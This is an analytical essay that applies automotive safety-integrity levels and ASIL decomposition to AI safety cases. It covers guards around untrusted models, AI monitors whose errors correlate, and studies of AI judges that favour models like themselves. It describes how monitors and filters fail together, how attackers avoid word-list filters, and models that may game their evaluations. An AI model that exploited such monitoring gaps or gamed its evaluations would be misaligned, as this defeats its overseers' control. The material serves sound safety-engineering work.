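OpenAI's newer approach is closer to the automotive one. In November 2026, its *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. More people can use the model at each stage, so the reviews depend on the setting as well as on capability. OpenAI could go further and grade the reviews. A hazard that was acceptable with a hundred researchers would then require stronger evidence before the public had access, even if the model had not changed.

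Engineers use a SIL to reduce a risk to a tolerable level, so they first have to decide what level is tolerable. Khlaaf argues that this makes SILs difficult to apply directly to AI, because AI fails in new and unpredictable ways that cannot be quantified as control system failures have been. An ASIL avoids part of this problem, but somebody still has to decide whether the work it requires is enough.

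### Do integrity levels work for ordinary software?

Safety engineers have argued about safety integrity levels (SILs) for decades. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Redmill complains that standards derive the levels in different ways and that none explains the concept satisfactorily, so companies often misunderstand and misuse it. AI developers who compare capability levels with SILs risk adding to the confusion.

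*Software SILs*, an article in the Safety-Critical Systems Club newsletter, raises a more damaging objection to the tables of methods, arguing that no technical basis links the recommended techniques to the failure rate that a SIL implies. Any link can hold only on average. Companies nevertheless follow the techniques and then claim the failure rate, which the article calls an abuse of the standard. This criticism applies less to ISO 26262, which sets no target failure rate for software. An ASIL D label on software is therefore evidence of careful work but not of a measured level of reliability.

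Some evidence suggests that a higher level does not always produce better code. In 2001, German and Mooney reported on an analysis of aviation software developed to the two highest levels of the standard DO-178B. They found one anomaly in every 6 to 60 lines of C, against one in 250 lines of SPARK, a language designed for critical software. About 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety. The two levels did not differ significantly, so the choice of language seems to have mattered more than the level. However, the comparison covered only neighbouring levels, so it does not show whether the lowest level would have done as well.

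Ladkin and his co-authors go further and argue that methods proven to produce good software are best practice at every level, so tables grading rigour by SIL are misleading. This is persuasive for methods that take little effort, such as automatic code checks, which a company should run on everything if they find serious faults. It is less persuasive for methods that take a lot of work, such as building a second independent version of a program. No company can do that for every component, so it needs some rule for choosing which ones.

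Other critics want to repair the levels. In *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal*, Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward propose a new scheme that includes a way to select the verification and validation techniques appropriate to each SIL. An AI version would require knowing which flaws each technique can find. A developer might know that a month of attack testing found 20 ways past its filters, but not how many remain or whether a second month would find most of them.

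Integrity levels can also be useful without predicting failure rates. They fix the minimum amount of work early, before a project comes under commercial pressure, and they determine how independent the assessor must be. An AI developer could adopt the independence rule now, without a theory of how neural networks fail, by requiring that the assessor for its most serious hazards have no part in deciding when to release the model.

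### What a table might look like for the two examples

The following table is an invented example of what a standard could require of a company whose coding agent works on pump software. It uses ISO 26262's symbols.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every change automatically against fixed rules for doses | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Hide known faults in the agent's changes and count how many reviewers catch | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
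| Repeat the tests for each new version of the model | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Test the agent on kinds of task it has not done before | o | + | ++ | ++ |
| Build a conventional barrier, such as a dose limiter, to the full level | o | + | + | ++ |
| Use an assessor from outside the team | o | + | ++ | ++ |

For a wrong dose calculation rated ASIL C, the company would need everything marked ++ in the third column, and would have to justify leaving out the barrier. If good test results for its reviewers lowered the event to ASIL B, the company could skip some of this work. The grades are guesses, and a standards body would have to find out whether each measure reduces failures enough to justify its grade. Companies could help by recording which measure caught each fault.

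A table for example B might include attack testing by outsiders, checks on who can use the model, and monitoring for repeated attempts to get past its filters. The cautious ratings for example B always give ASIL D, so the table would need little more than the ASIL D column, and the developer would have to do everything in it.

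## How does ASIL decomposition work, and how has it been carried over to AI?

A developer that cannot build its model to ASIL D may be able to use ASIL decomposition to shift most of the burden to another, independent part of the system. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives three cases where this helps: an element is too complex to develop to a high ASIL, doing so would cost too much, or the element's makers did not follow ISO 26262. All three apply to frontier models. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), decomposition was the only known way to lower a learned component's ASIL after the hazard analysis.

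### The permitted splits

Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) sets out the splits engineers may use. No Magic, a maker of engineering software, also lists them in its documentation.

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

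The first letter is the level to which engineers develop the part, and the letter in brackets is the level of the safety goal. For example, engineers develop a part marked B(D) to ASIL B to help meet an ASIL D safety goal.

The table is easy to remember if you count QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. The two parts of every permitted split then add up to the original level. Engineers may choose levels higher than those in the table, but not lower.

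Engineers may also split a requirement more than once. An ASIL D requirement can become C(D) and A(D), and the C(D) part can become B(D) and A(D). Splitting the B(D) part into two A(D) parts then leaves four parts at A(D). But no number of QM parts adds up to an ASIL, so a chat service with ten filters, all built under ordinary quality control, could not use these rules to claim even ASIL A.

### The conditions

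Each part must satisfy the original requirement by itself. Two filters that each screen half of a model's answers do not qualify, because an answer that gets past one filter never reaches the other.

Engineers must also show that the parts are sufficiently independent. If they cannot, both parts keep the original level. Two copies of the same program share every design flaw, so ISO considers duplication generally insufficient for lowering the level. A component that switches between the two parts normally keeps the original level too, since its failure could defeat both. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which replaced the 2011 edition, added guidance on analysing dependent failures, in which one part's failure causes the other's or both failures have the same cause.

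When switching a part off would not prevent the harm, engineers must also show that enough of the system will keep working. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a car is safe once it has switched off a faulty function, which is untrue of a car that is driving itself.

Decomposition does not relax the limits on random hardware failures, which stay at those of the original level however engineers split the requirement.

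### A motor that must not start at speed

*Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) works through a vehicle function in which a processor reads several sensors and starts an electric motor. The paper leaves the function abstract, but the motor could be one that opens a van's sliding door. The safety goal, rated ASIL D, is that the motor must not start when it shouldn't. Any one of the sensors could cause a false start, so the sensors and the processor all inherit ASIL D.

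The first reduction in safety requirements comes from the motor's design rather than from decomposition. This type of motor turns only if it receives three precisely timed signals, which the circuit driving it could not produce by accident, so the engineers can develop both the circuit and the motor to QM.

Next they go back to the hazard analysis and find that a false start is dangerous only above a certain speed. They add a speed sensor and a rule that blocks the motor above that speed. This safety mechanism does not lower any level by itself, because it still shares a processor with the main program.

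Even if they separated the two programs on that processor, both would depend on the same memory and operating system, so they move the blocking rule to a small separate chip with its own clock and power supply. The chip runs no software and costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. It can prevent every dangerous start by itself, so the chip and the speed sensor are rated D(D), and the main processor drops to QM(D).

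The other two splits look worse here. B(D) + B(D) would require two full processors running differently designed software, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive. C(D) + A(D) could make sense if the project had to reuse an older, simpler chip that could reach only ASIL A. They add that decomposition is optional and that proving independence sometimes takes more work than decomposition saves.

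### Why the levels do not multiply

The permitted splits look like a probability calculation. If each level stood for a tenfold drop in the chance of failure, adding levels would be the same as multiplying the parts' chances of failure, and two ASIL B parts would make an ASIL D system.

ASIL decomposition mainly concerns systematic failures. It rests on a judgement that two teams working carefully on different designs are unlikely to make mistakes that defeat both parts at once. The levels can't be multiplied like probabilities, because developing a part to ASIL B provides evidence of careful work but not a probability that the part will fail.

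Even for random hardware failures, engineers cannot find the rate of double failures by multiplying two hourly rates. Suppose two parts each fail at a rate λ, and a failure goes unnoticed for *T* hours. Double failures then occur at a rate of about 2λ²*T* per hour. With λ = 10⁻⁷ and *T* = 1,000 hours, that is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. Checking the parts ten times as often cuts this rate by a factor of ten.

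### An attempt to apply the rules to AI

*ASIL Decomposition*, a page on the Delegation Risk Framework website, applies these rules directly to AI systems. Ozzie Gooen was the site's main author and had substantial help from the AI model Claude. He proposes splitting a critical AI decision between a machine learning component and a rule-based check, each at the equivalent of ASIL B.

Gooen justifies the split with the calculation 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, which he labels "ASIL B × ASIL B ≈ ASIL D". The multiplication is correct for two independent parts that each fail once in 10,000 uses. But his table sets the ASIL B target at 10⁻⁷, and multiplying two of those gives 10⁻¹⁴, a million times lower than his ASIL D target.

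He also lists A + A as a valid split of ASIL C. ISO 26262 permits only B + A or C + QM, and two ASIL As make only an ASIL B. The mistake would not have shown up in his arithmetic, because his target for ASIL A is 10⁻⁶, and multiplying two of those gives 10⁻¹², far below his target for ASIL C.

More seriously, the two parts in his worked example may not be redundant. The example is an emergency braking system, which must not fail to brake. Gooen gives ASIL B to a camera that detects obstacles and ASIL B to a laser scanner (lidar) that confirms them. If "confirms" means that the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle, a miss by either one stops it from braking. If each independently missed 1% of obstacles, the car would fail to brake for about 2% of them, while a redundant pair would miss only 0.01%. To be redundant, each part must be able to brake the car alone, but then the car will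 also brake for false alarms from either one. Requiring both to agree is the right rule when the danger is a wrong action, such as an AI agent deleting a database.

Gooen also proposes a formula for checkers, under which a checker that catches 95% of failures reduces a $10,000 risk to $500. This is right if the missed failures are as costly on average as the others. If the missed 5% cause half of the losses, $5,000 of risk remains.

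Gooen notes that decomposition assumes known failure modes, independent failures, stable failure rates and measurable coverage, and that AI may violate all four assumptions. He warns that two models trained on the same data may learn the same biases, and that one adversarial input may fool both. He advises assigning AI components a lower level than the calculation suggests, adding margin, and including fallbacks that do not use AI. In Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site*, he says that the site took a few days to write, that some details may be hallucinated and that its formulas are illustrative. His cautions are sounder than the calculation, and a developer could adopt them without using it.

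### Can redundancy reduce the amount of testing?

Self-driving car engineers do multiply probabilities, but to reduce the driving data they need to validate safety. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving. To guarantee a rate of one per billion hours, a company would need data from about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, of driving. They argue that using independent perception systems would greatly reduce the data needed.

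Suppose a car has two systems, either of which can prevent a crash, and each fails in a given hour with probability *p*. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability *p*². To bring this down to 10⁻⁹, each system needs a *p* of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which takes around 30,000 hours of data to show, instead of the billion needed to show 10⁻⁹ directly.

Decomposition requires the systems to fail independently, though the independence does not have to be perfect. If they fail together 100 times as often as independence implies, each needs a *p* of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and ten times as much data, which is still far less than testing the combined system directly would take. But somebody has to justify the figure of 100. Measuring it on the road would mean waiting for double failures, and at one per billion hours that would take as long as the test the company hoped to avoid.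 So the case for independence has to come mostly from understanding how each system works.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In its example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The paper estimates their miss probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, since a sensor with no misses so far may still miss one later.

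If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. Werling and colleagues assume the three sensors are independent because they work on different physical principles. They make this assumption only for this first analysis, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependence.

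That analysis matters because the sensors can fail together. If one encounter in 10,000 happens in weather that blinds all three, the true chance of a miss is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the estimate. A test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such weather. A camera blinded by fog has not malfunctioned, so an analysis that looks only for shared faults might overlook the problem. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) therefore extends the analysis of dependent failures to such technological shortcomings.

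In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) try to build the redundancy into a single neural network. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would have a separate branch for each kind of sensor. The branches would feed a shared internal representation, so the car could still interpret the scene if one sensor failed. Kirchner and colleagues compare the branches to the independent parts in ASIL decomposition, but leave verifying that the branches are independent to future work.

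The comparison holds for a broken camera but not for a flaw in the network. The two branches share every later stage, and under ISO's rules a shared stage would presumably keep the original ASIL. In the design described, the branches also merge early, because the system projects the lidar data onto the camera's image before the network processes either.

### A trusted guard around an untrusted model

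Splitting D into D + QM is the most promising option for AI because it places the fewest requirements on the model, which needs only ordinary quality control. The level D requirements all apply to a safety mechanism that can prevent the harm by itself. ISO recommends giving the higher level to the safety mechanism, which is usually smaller and simpler than the function it protects.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose essentially this split, though they do not start from the ASIL rules. They consider it infeasible at present to assure AI by keeping faults out, so they would tolerate faults and surround the model with guards. They trace the approach to methods for using off-the-shelf software in critical systems, including car software that has no ASIL.

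*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) complains that none of the company or national frameworks it examined mentioned such an architecture. Companies mostly tested the model and then adjusted it, which the paper compares to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI's Control Room, which halts research jobs from outside the model, is closer to what the paper recommends.

Cars already contain guards like this. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that could steer too forcefully for any driver to resist. A limiter developed to ASIL D caps the steering force without needing cameras or AI. The rest of the system can usually be QM, because a driver can correct the gentler errors that remain. From Level 3 upwards, the limiter is no longer enough, because the driver may stop watching the road. Even a gentle drift out of the lane is then dangerous, and only a system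 that can detect the lane can prevent it.

AI agents offer many opportunities for simple guards. Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $500 a day on computing time. The payment system can add up the agent's purchases and refuse any that would exceed the limit. This check does not depend on the agent's reasons for buying. The company must make sure the agent has no other way to pay and cannot change the limit. The payment system must also keep its own total, because a guard that relied on the agent's accounts would fail whenever those accounts were wrong.

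The table shows how far conventional guards can go.

| Requirement | What a conventional guard could check | Does the guard satisfy it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends no more than $500 a day | The total of its payments | Yes |
| The agent never alters customer records | Whether its account has write access | Yes |
| The agent never sends source code outside the company | The destination of each connection | Yes, unless the agent may also write to outsiders |
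| The agent never introduces a bug | Whether the code obeys fixed rules | No, because code can obey the rules and still be wrong |
| The chat model never helps anyone build a biological weapon | Whether the answer contains listed words | No, because the model can give the same help in other words |

The exact wording of a requirement can determine whether a guard works. A guard that blocks only "delete" commands would still let an agent overwrite every customer record with blanks. Removing write access is safer, but the company may not accept this because it also prevents the agent from making useful changes.

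### When the guard has to understand

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard needs well-defined requirements to recognise errors, and that many guards need AI to perceive the world. They propose building in layers, with a guard that uses some AI inside a simpler guard, until the last layer is conventional.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a conventional monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checked that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres kept a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 difficult ones, with glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 79%.

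In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang would add a rule against this, but the monitor would need another source of information to identify the supposed statue as a person. A rule that starts from objects already classified as pedestrians also cannot catch a pedestrian the detector never detected. The monitor is therefore a useful extra check but not half of a valid decomposition, because it cannot meet the requirement "detect every pedestrian" by itself.

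The problem is worse for free text. In example B, where someone seeking a biological weapon misuses the public chat model, a guard would have to judge whether an answer is dangerous. A list of forbidden words is simple enough to develop to ASIL D, but an attacker can avoid the words. A second AI model might recognise dangerous answers in other wordings, but nobody knows how to develop that model to ASIL D. Putting the word list around the second model does not help, because the list still cannot recognise the dangerous answers that the model misses.

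The developer could change the requirement to something a simple guard can check. For example, it might offer a model with advanced biology skills only to researchers whose identity it has verified, and give the public a model that lacks those skills. A conventional login system could enforce the separation without reading any answers. A verified researcher could still misuse the stronger model. The developer would also have to show that the public model lacks the skills, which is an inability argument like Google DeepMind's.

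### Splitting a requirement for example A

In example A, a wrong infusion pump dose that nobody catches is ASIL C, and so is the requirement that no version of the software may reach a pump unless an engineer has approved it. The company could split this requirement as C(C) + QM(C):

- **Release gate, C(C):** refuse any version whose digital fingerprint does not match one that an engineer has signed. (The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole program, and in practice any edit changes it.)
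- **Agent, QM(C):** submit only approved versions for release.

The gate satisfies the requirement alone, because it stops an unapproved version whatever the agent does. An agent that followed its instruction would also satisfy it. For the two to be independent, the agent must have no access to the engineers' signing keys, the gate's code or the server that runs it. The company also has to check who wrote the gate, because an agent that wrote it could have built the same misunderstanding into both parts.

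Refusing a release is normally safe because the pumps keep running the previous version. But if that version has a dangerous fault and the gate breaks down, patients must wait for the repair. ISO's condition on availability then applies, and the company might need a spare gate built to the same level.

This split does not protect against an error that an engineer approves, so the company needs a second requirement that no pump delivers more than a safe maximum dose. A conventional dose limiter in the pump can take C(C), and the dosing calculation, which the agent may have written, can take QM(C). This second split lowers the calculation's rating only for overdoses, because ISO requires engineers to split each requirement separately. If an underdose is also rated ASIL C, the calculation stays at ASIL C until the company adds a guard against underdoses, such as an independent flow sensor that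 sounds an alarm early enough for a nurse to act.

The company could also split the first requirement as B(C) + A(C) and stop relying on the agent. The release gate would take B(C), and a signature check inside each pump would take A(C). Either can reject unapproved software on its own, and neither uses AI. But if both checks use the same signing key, the company would have to keep each at ASIL C, because anyone who steals that key can get past both.

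## Are AI safeguards independent enough to share a safety requirement?

Two safeguards can share a safety requirement only if whatever defeats one is unlikely to defeat the other. Engineers check this with dependent failure analysis, which looks for any single fault or event that could defeat both. Experiments suggest that two AI monitors usually share too many failures to pass this check. An AI monitor and a set of fixed rules may share far fewer.

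### What an assessor looks for

Some dependent failures are cascading, as when a coding agent gets stuck in a loop and produces so much output that its monitor times out and lets everything through. Others have a common cause, as when a data centre loses its cooling and both the agent and its monitor stop. McDermid and colleagues also describe common mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. Two monitors built on the same model could both approve a dangerous change without any visible sign of a fault.

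The assessor takes each pair of parts that the safety case treats as independent and asks questions such as these:

- Can one part change, overload or switch off the other?
- Do both depend on the same server, network, password or power supply?
- Do both read the same input, or a summary that the same program wrote?
- Did the same people design both, or test both on the same cases?
- If one part fails silently, will anyone notice before the other fails too?

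If two parts share a power supply, engineers can add a second one and still split the safety requirement between them. A shared misunderstanding is harder to remove, because both parts may pass every test the company has thought of.

### What AI safeguards have in common

AI safeguards can share causes of failure that ordinary electronics do not have:

| Shared cause | How it could defeat both safeguards |
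|---|---|
| Training data | Neither model has seen a rare kind of dangerous code, or both have learned the same false belief |
| Base model | A developer adapts one model into both an agent and its monitor, and each keeps the original's blind spots |
| Developer | One team decides what counts as dangerous, and both safeguards follow its mistake |
| Input | Both read the same misleading comment in a program and believe it |

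McDermid and colleagues consider training data the most obvious concern, because two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. They would also want engineers to check whether safeguards adapted from one base model inherit its weaknesses.

These links may be hard for a customer to see. The company in example A, whose coding agent works on infusion pump software, might buy monitors from two suppliers without knowing that both had adapted the same open-weight model. It can ask each supplier to name the base model. Training data is harder to compare because developers rarely publish it in full, and many of them use much of the same public text.

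### What a small overlap costs

Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of harmful outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that makes both monitors miss the same output. These shared misses make up 0.1% of harmful outputs. The other misses, 0.9% for each monitor, coincide by chance in about 0.008% of harmful outputs. In total, about 0.11% of harmful outputs get past both monitors, nearly all because of shared causes. This is roughly eleven times the figure for independent monitors.

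Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for the rate at which two checkers are both wrong:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their separate error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies it to two monitors that each miss 1%.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Compared with independent monitors |
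|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 time |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 0.26 | 0.27% | 27 times |
| 0.36 | 0.37% | 37 times |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times |

The values 0.26 and 0.36 come from Gorbett and colleagues' own experiment, in which 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true and simple classifiers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But choosing different families hardly reduced shared errors. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from one family, and 8.9% of the time when they came from different families. With a second type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

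These models made so many errors that chance accounted for about half of the errors they shared. Chance would account for very few of the joint misses between monitors that each miss only 1% of cases, so the same drop in correlation would cut their joint misses by about a quarter. Mixing model families may therefore help accurate monitors more than the experiment suggests, but the monitors would still be far from independent.

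Two monitors can miss the same harmful outputs even if they share no design or data, because some outputs are hard for any monitor to catch. Suppose each monitor misses half of the hardest 1% of harmful outputs and 0.5% of the rest, with misses independent within each group. Each monitor misses about 1% overall, but both miss about 0.25%, which is 25 times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent overall.

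### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program, run all the versions and accept the majority answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.

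Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result shows that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying failure rates, though a second version may still help. Those teams had much less in common than two language models trained on the same text.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

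*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement on the second leaderboard was about seven percentage points higher for models from the same company and eight points higher for models with the same base architecture, but most of the agreement remained between models that shared neither.

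This is good evidence of shared causes, but it does not show how often two monitors are both wrong about a harmful output, which is the number a safety case needs. A monitor that can only allow or block has one way to be wrong about a harmful output, by allowing it, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured something closer to this. Nine models from seven families acted as judges, deciding whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

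*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With a φ of 0.391, the nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the total to 1.9, apparently because the best judges fail on the same hard items. Some of the errors were judgement calls, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But even on items where people largely agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

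Checking safeguards two at a time can also understate the risk that all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), although the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. A developer that relies on three or more safeguards should therefore count how often they all fail at once.

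### Does the overlap grow with capability?

The evidence so far suggests that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. After adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, they found that mistakes were more similar in the more capable groups. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

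Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so today's monitors may behave differently. Better monitors can also let less harm through even if their misses overlap more. Suppose each monitor's miss rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, while the shared part of its misses rises from a tenth to a half. The proportion of harmful outputs that get past both monitors then falls from about 0.11% to about 0.05%. But the second monitor now catches only half of what the first one misses, compared with almost nine-tenths before. This weakens the case for splitting a requirement between the two monitors, even though the system is safer.

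### Can one AI vouch for another?

Some proposed safety cases for very capable models rely on deference, in which an AI adviser assures people that another model is safe. McDermid and colleagues object that "AI is guarding AI", which seems prone to common mode failures unless the adviser is a different model with different training data. They consider the danger greater if a model has learned to game its evaluation.

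Goel and colleagues found support for the objection when they asked nine models to judge other models' answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A monitor may therefore be worst at catching the errors of an agent that closely resembles it.

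Combining different methods could make safeguards more independent. A fixed rule has no training data, and an access limit works without interpreting what the agent writes. People also learn differently from models, and Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. However, that estimate measures independence within each panel, so it doesn't show how independent people are of models.

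Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested rules and AI judges together on 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as deleting a database. Of these, 560 should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that looked for patterns in the text of each action. The others were AI judges that read the same text.

| Pair | Missed by each | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
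|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges from one supplier | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught about half of what the first one missed, while the rules caught nearly 90%, despite being less accurate than the second judge. Using judges from different suppliers made little difference. Yang could not establish how much of the overlap in the judges' errors came from cases that were hard for both, and estimates ranged from 32% to 62%. If difficulty is the main cause, changing suppliers would probably not help much.

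Yang does not claim that the rules and the judge are independent. Only seven actions got past both, so the true rate of joint misses could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The rules also missed 53% of 87 harmful actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud computing. Even if the two were independent, decomposition requires each to satisfy the safety requirement alone, and rules that miss 13% of dangerous actions could hardly do that.

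### What measurement would justify a split?

A developer should run both safeguards on the same harmful cases and count how many get past both, because that number can't be worked out from their separate scores. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through.

The number of harmful test cases needed depends on the joint miss rate being claimed. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence takes about 300 cases without a joint miss, by the same statistics as for failure-free operating hours. Two independent monitors that each miss 1% of cases would have a joint miss rate of 0.01%, and ruling out that rate takes about 30,000. But such monitors would jointly miss about three of those 30,000, so they would probably fail the test, and a realistic one would have to be larger.

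Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the much lower failure rates of life-critical software. They also consider subjective arguments too weak to justify assuming it. An AI developer can therefore use testing to expose a bad split of a safety requirement, but a good split also needs safeguards designed to share few causes of failure.

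The test cases should resemble the real deployment and include kinds of harm that neither safeguard's designers had in mind. A deliberate adversary can also cause the safeguards to fail together in ways that random testing would not show. The developer should decide before testing whether a request for human review counts as a catch, because changing this rule reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The developer should also record which model version answers each request. In 50 of 112 batches, one of Yang's judges ran on a version he had not requested.

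Two quicker checks can help a developer reject a pair of monitors early. In one, Gorbett and colleagues give both models a claim and its opposite. In example A, these could be "this change can raise the dose above the limit" and "this change cannot raise the dose above the limit". If both monitors accept both statements, they share an error, and the developer can detect it without knowing which statement is true. The check misses cases where both monitors accept only the false statement, so passing it does not prove independence.

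The other check needs only ordinary responses. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar two models' responses were in structure by how well a program could compress them together. Among 38 models, pairs with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of questions, but the relationship was modest. A developer could use this measure to choose which pairs to test, but not to justify splitting a safety requirement between them.

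### Which safeguards could share a requirement?

The table applies these findings to example A and to example B, in which someone seeking a biological weapon misuses the public chat model.

| Safeguards | What they may share | Could they share a requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| A: two AI monitors adapted from one model | Base model, training data and input | No |
| A: an AI monitor and text-matching rules | Input, and the company's idea of what is dangerous | Only if each can meet the requirement alone |
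| A: the dosing calculation and a dose limiter in the pump | The specified maximum dose, and possibly a sensor | Yes, for overdoses, once engineers have dealt with those links |
| B: refusal training and an AI filter on answers | Developer, definition of danger, and probably training data | No |
| B: an AI filter and a login system that keeps unverified users away from a specialist biology model | Possibly servers and administrators | Yes, for keeping that model's help from unverified users, if the login system carries the full level |

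A company can still run two monitors that fail the independence test, because the second may catch enough of what the first misses to be worth running. But the company cannot use either monitor to justify a lower level for the other.
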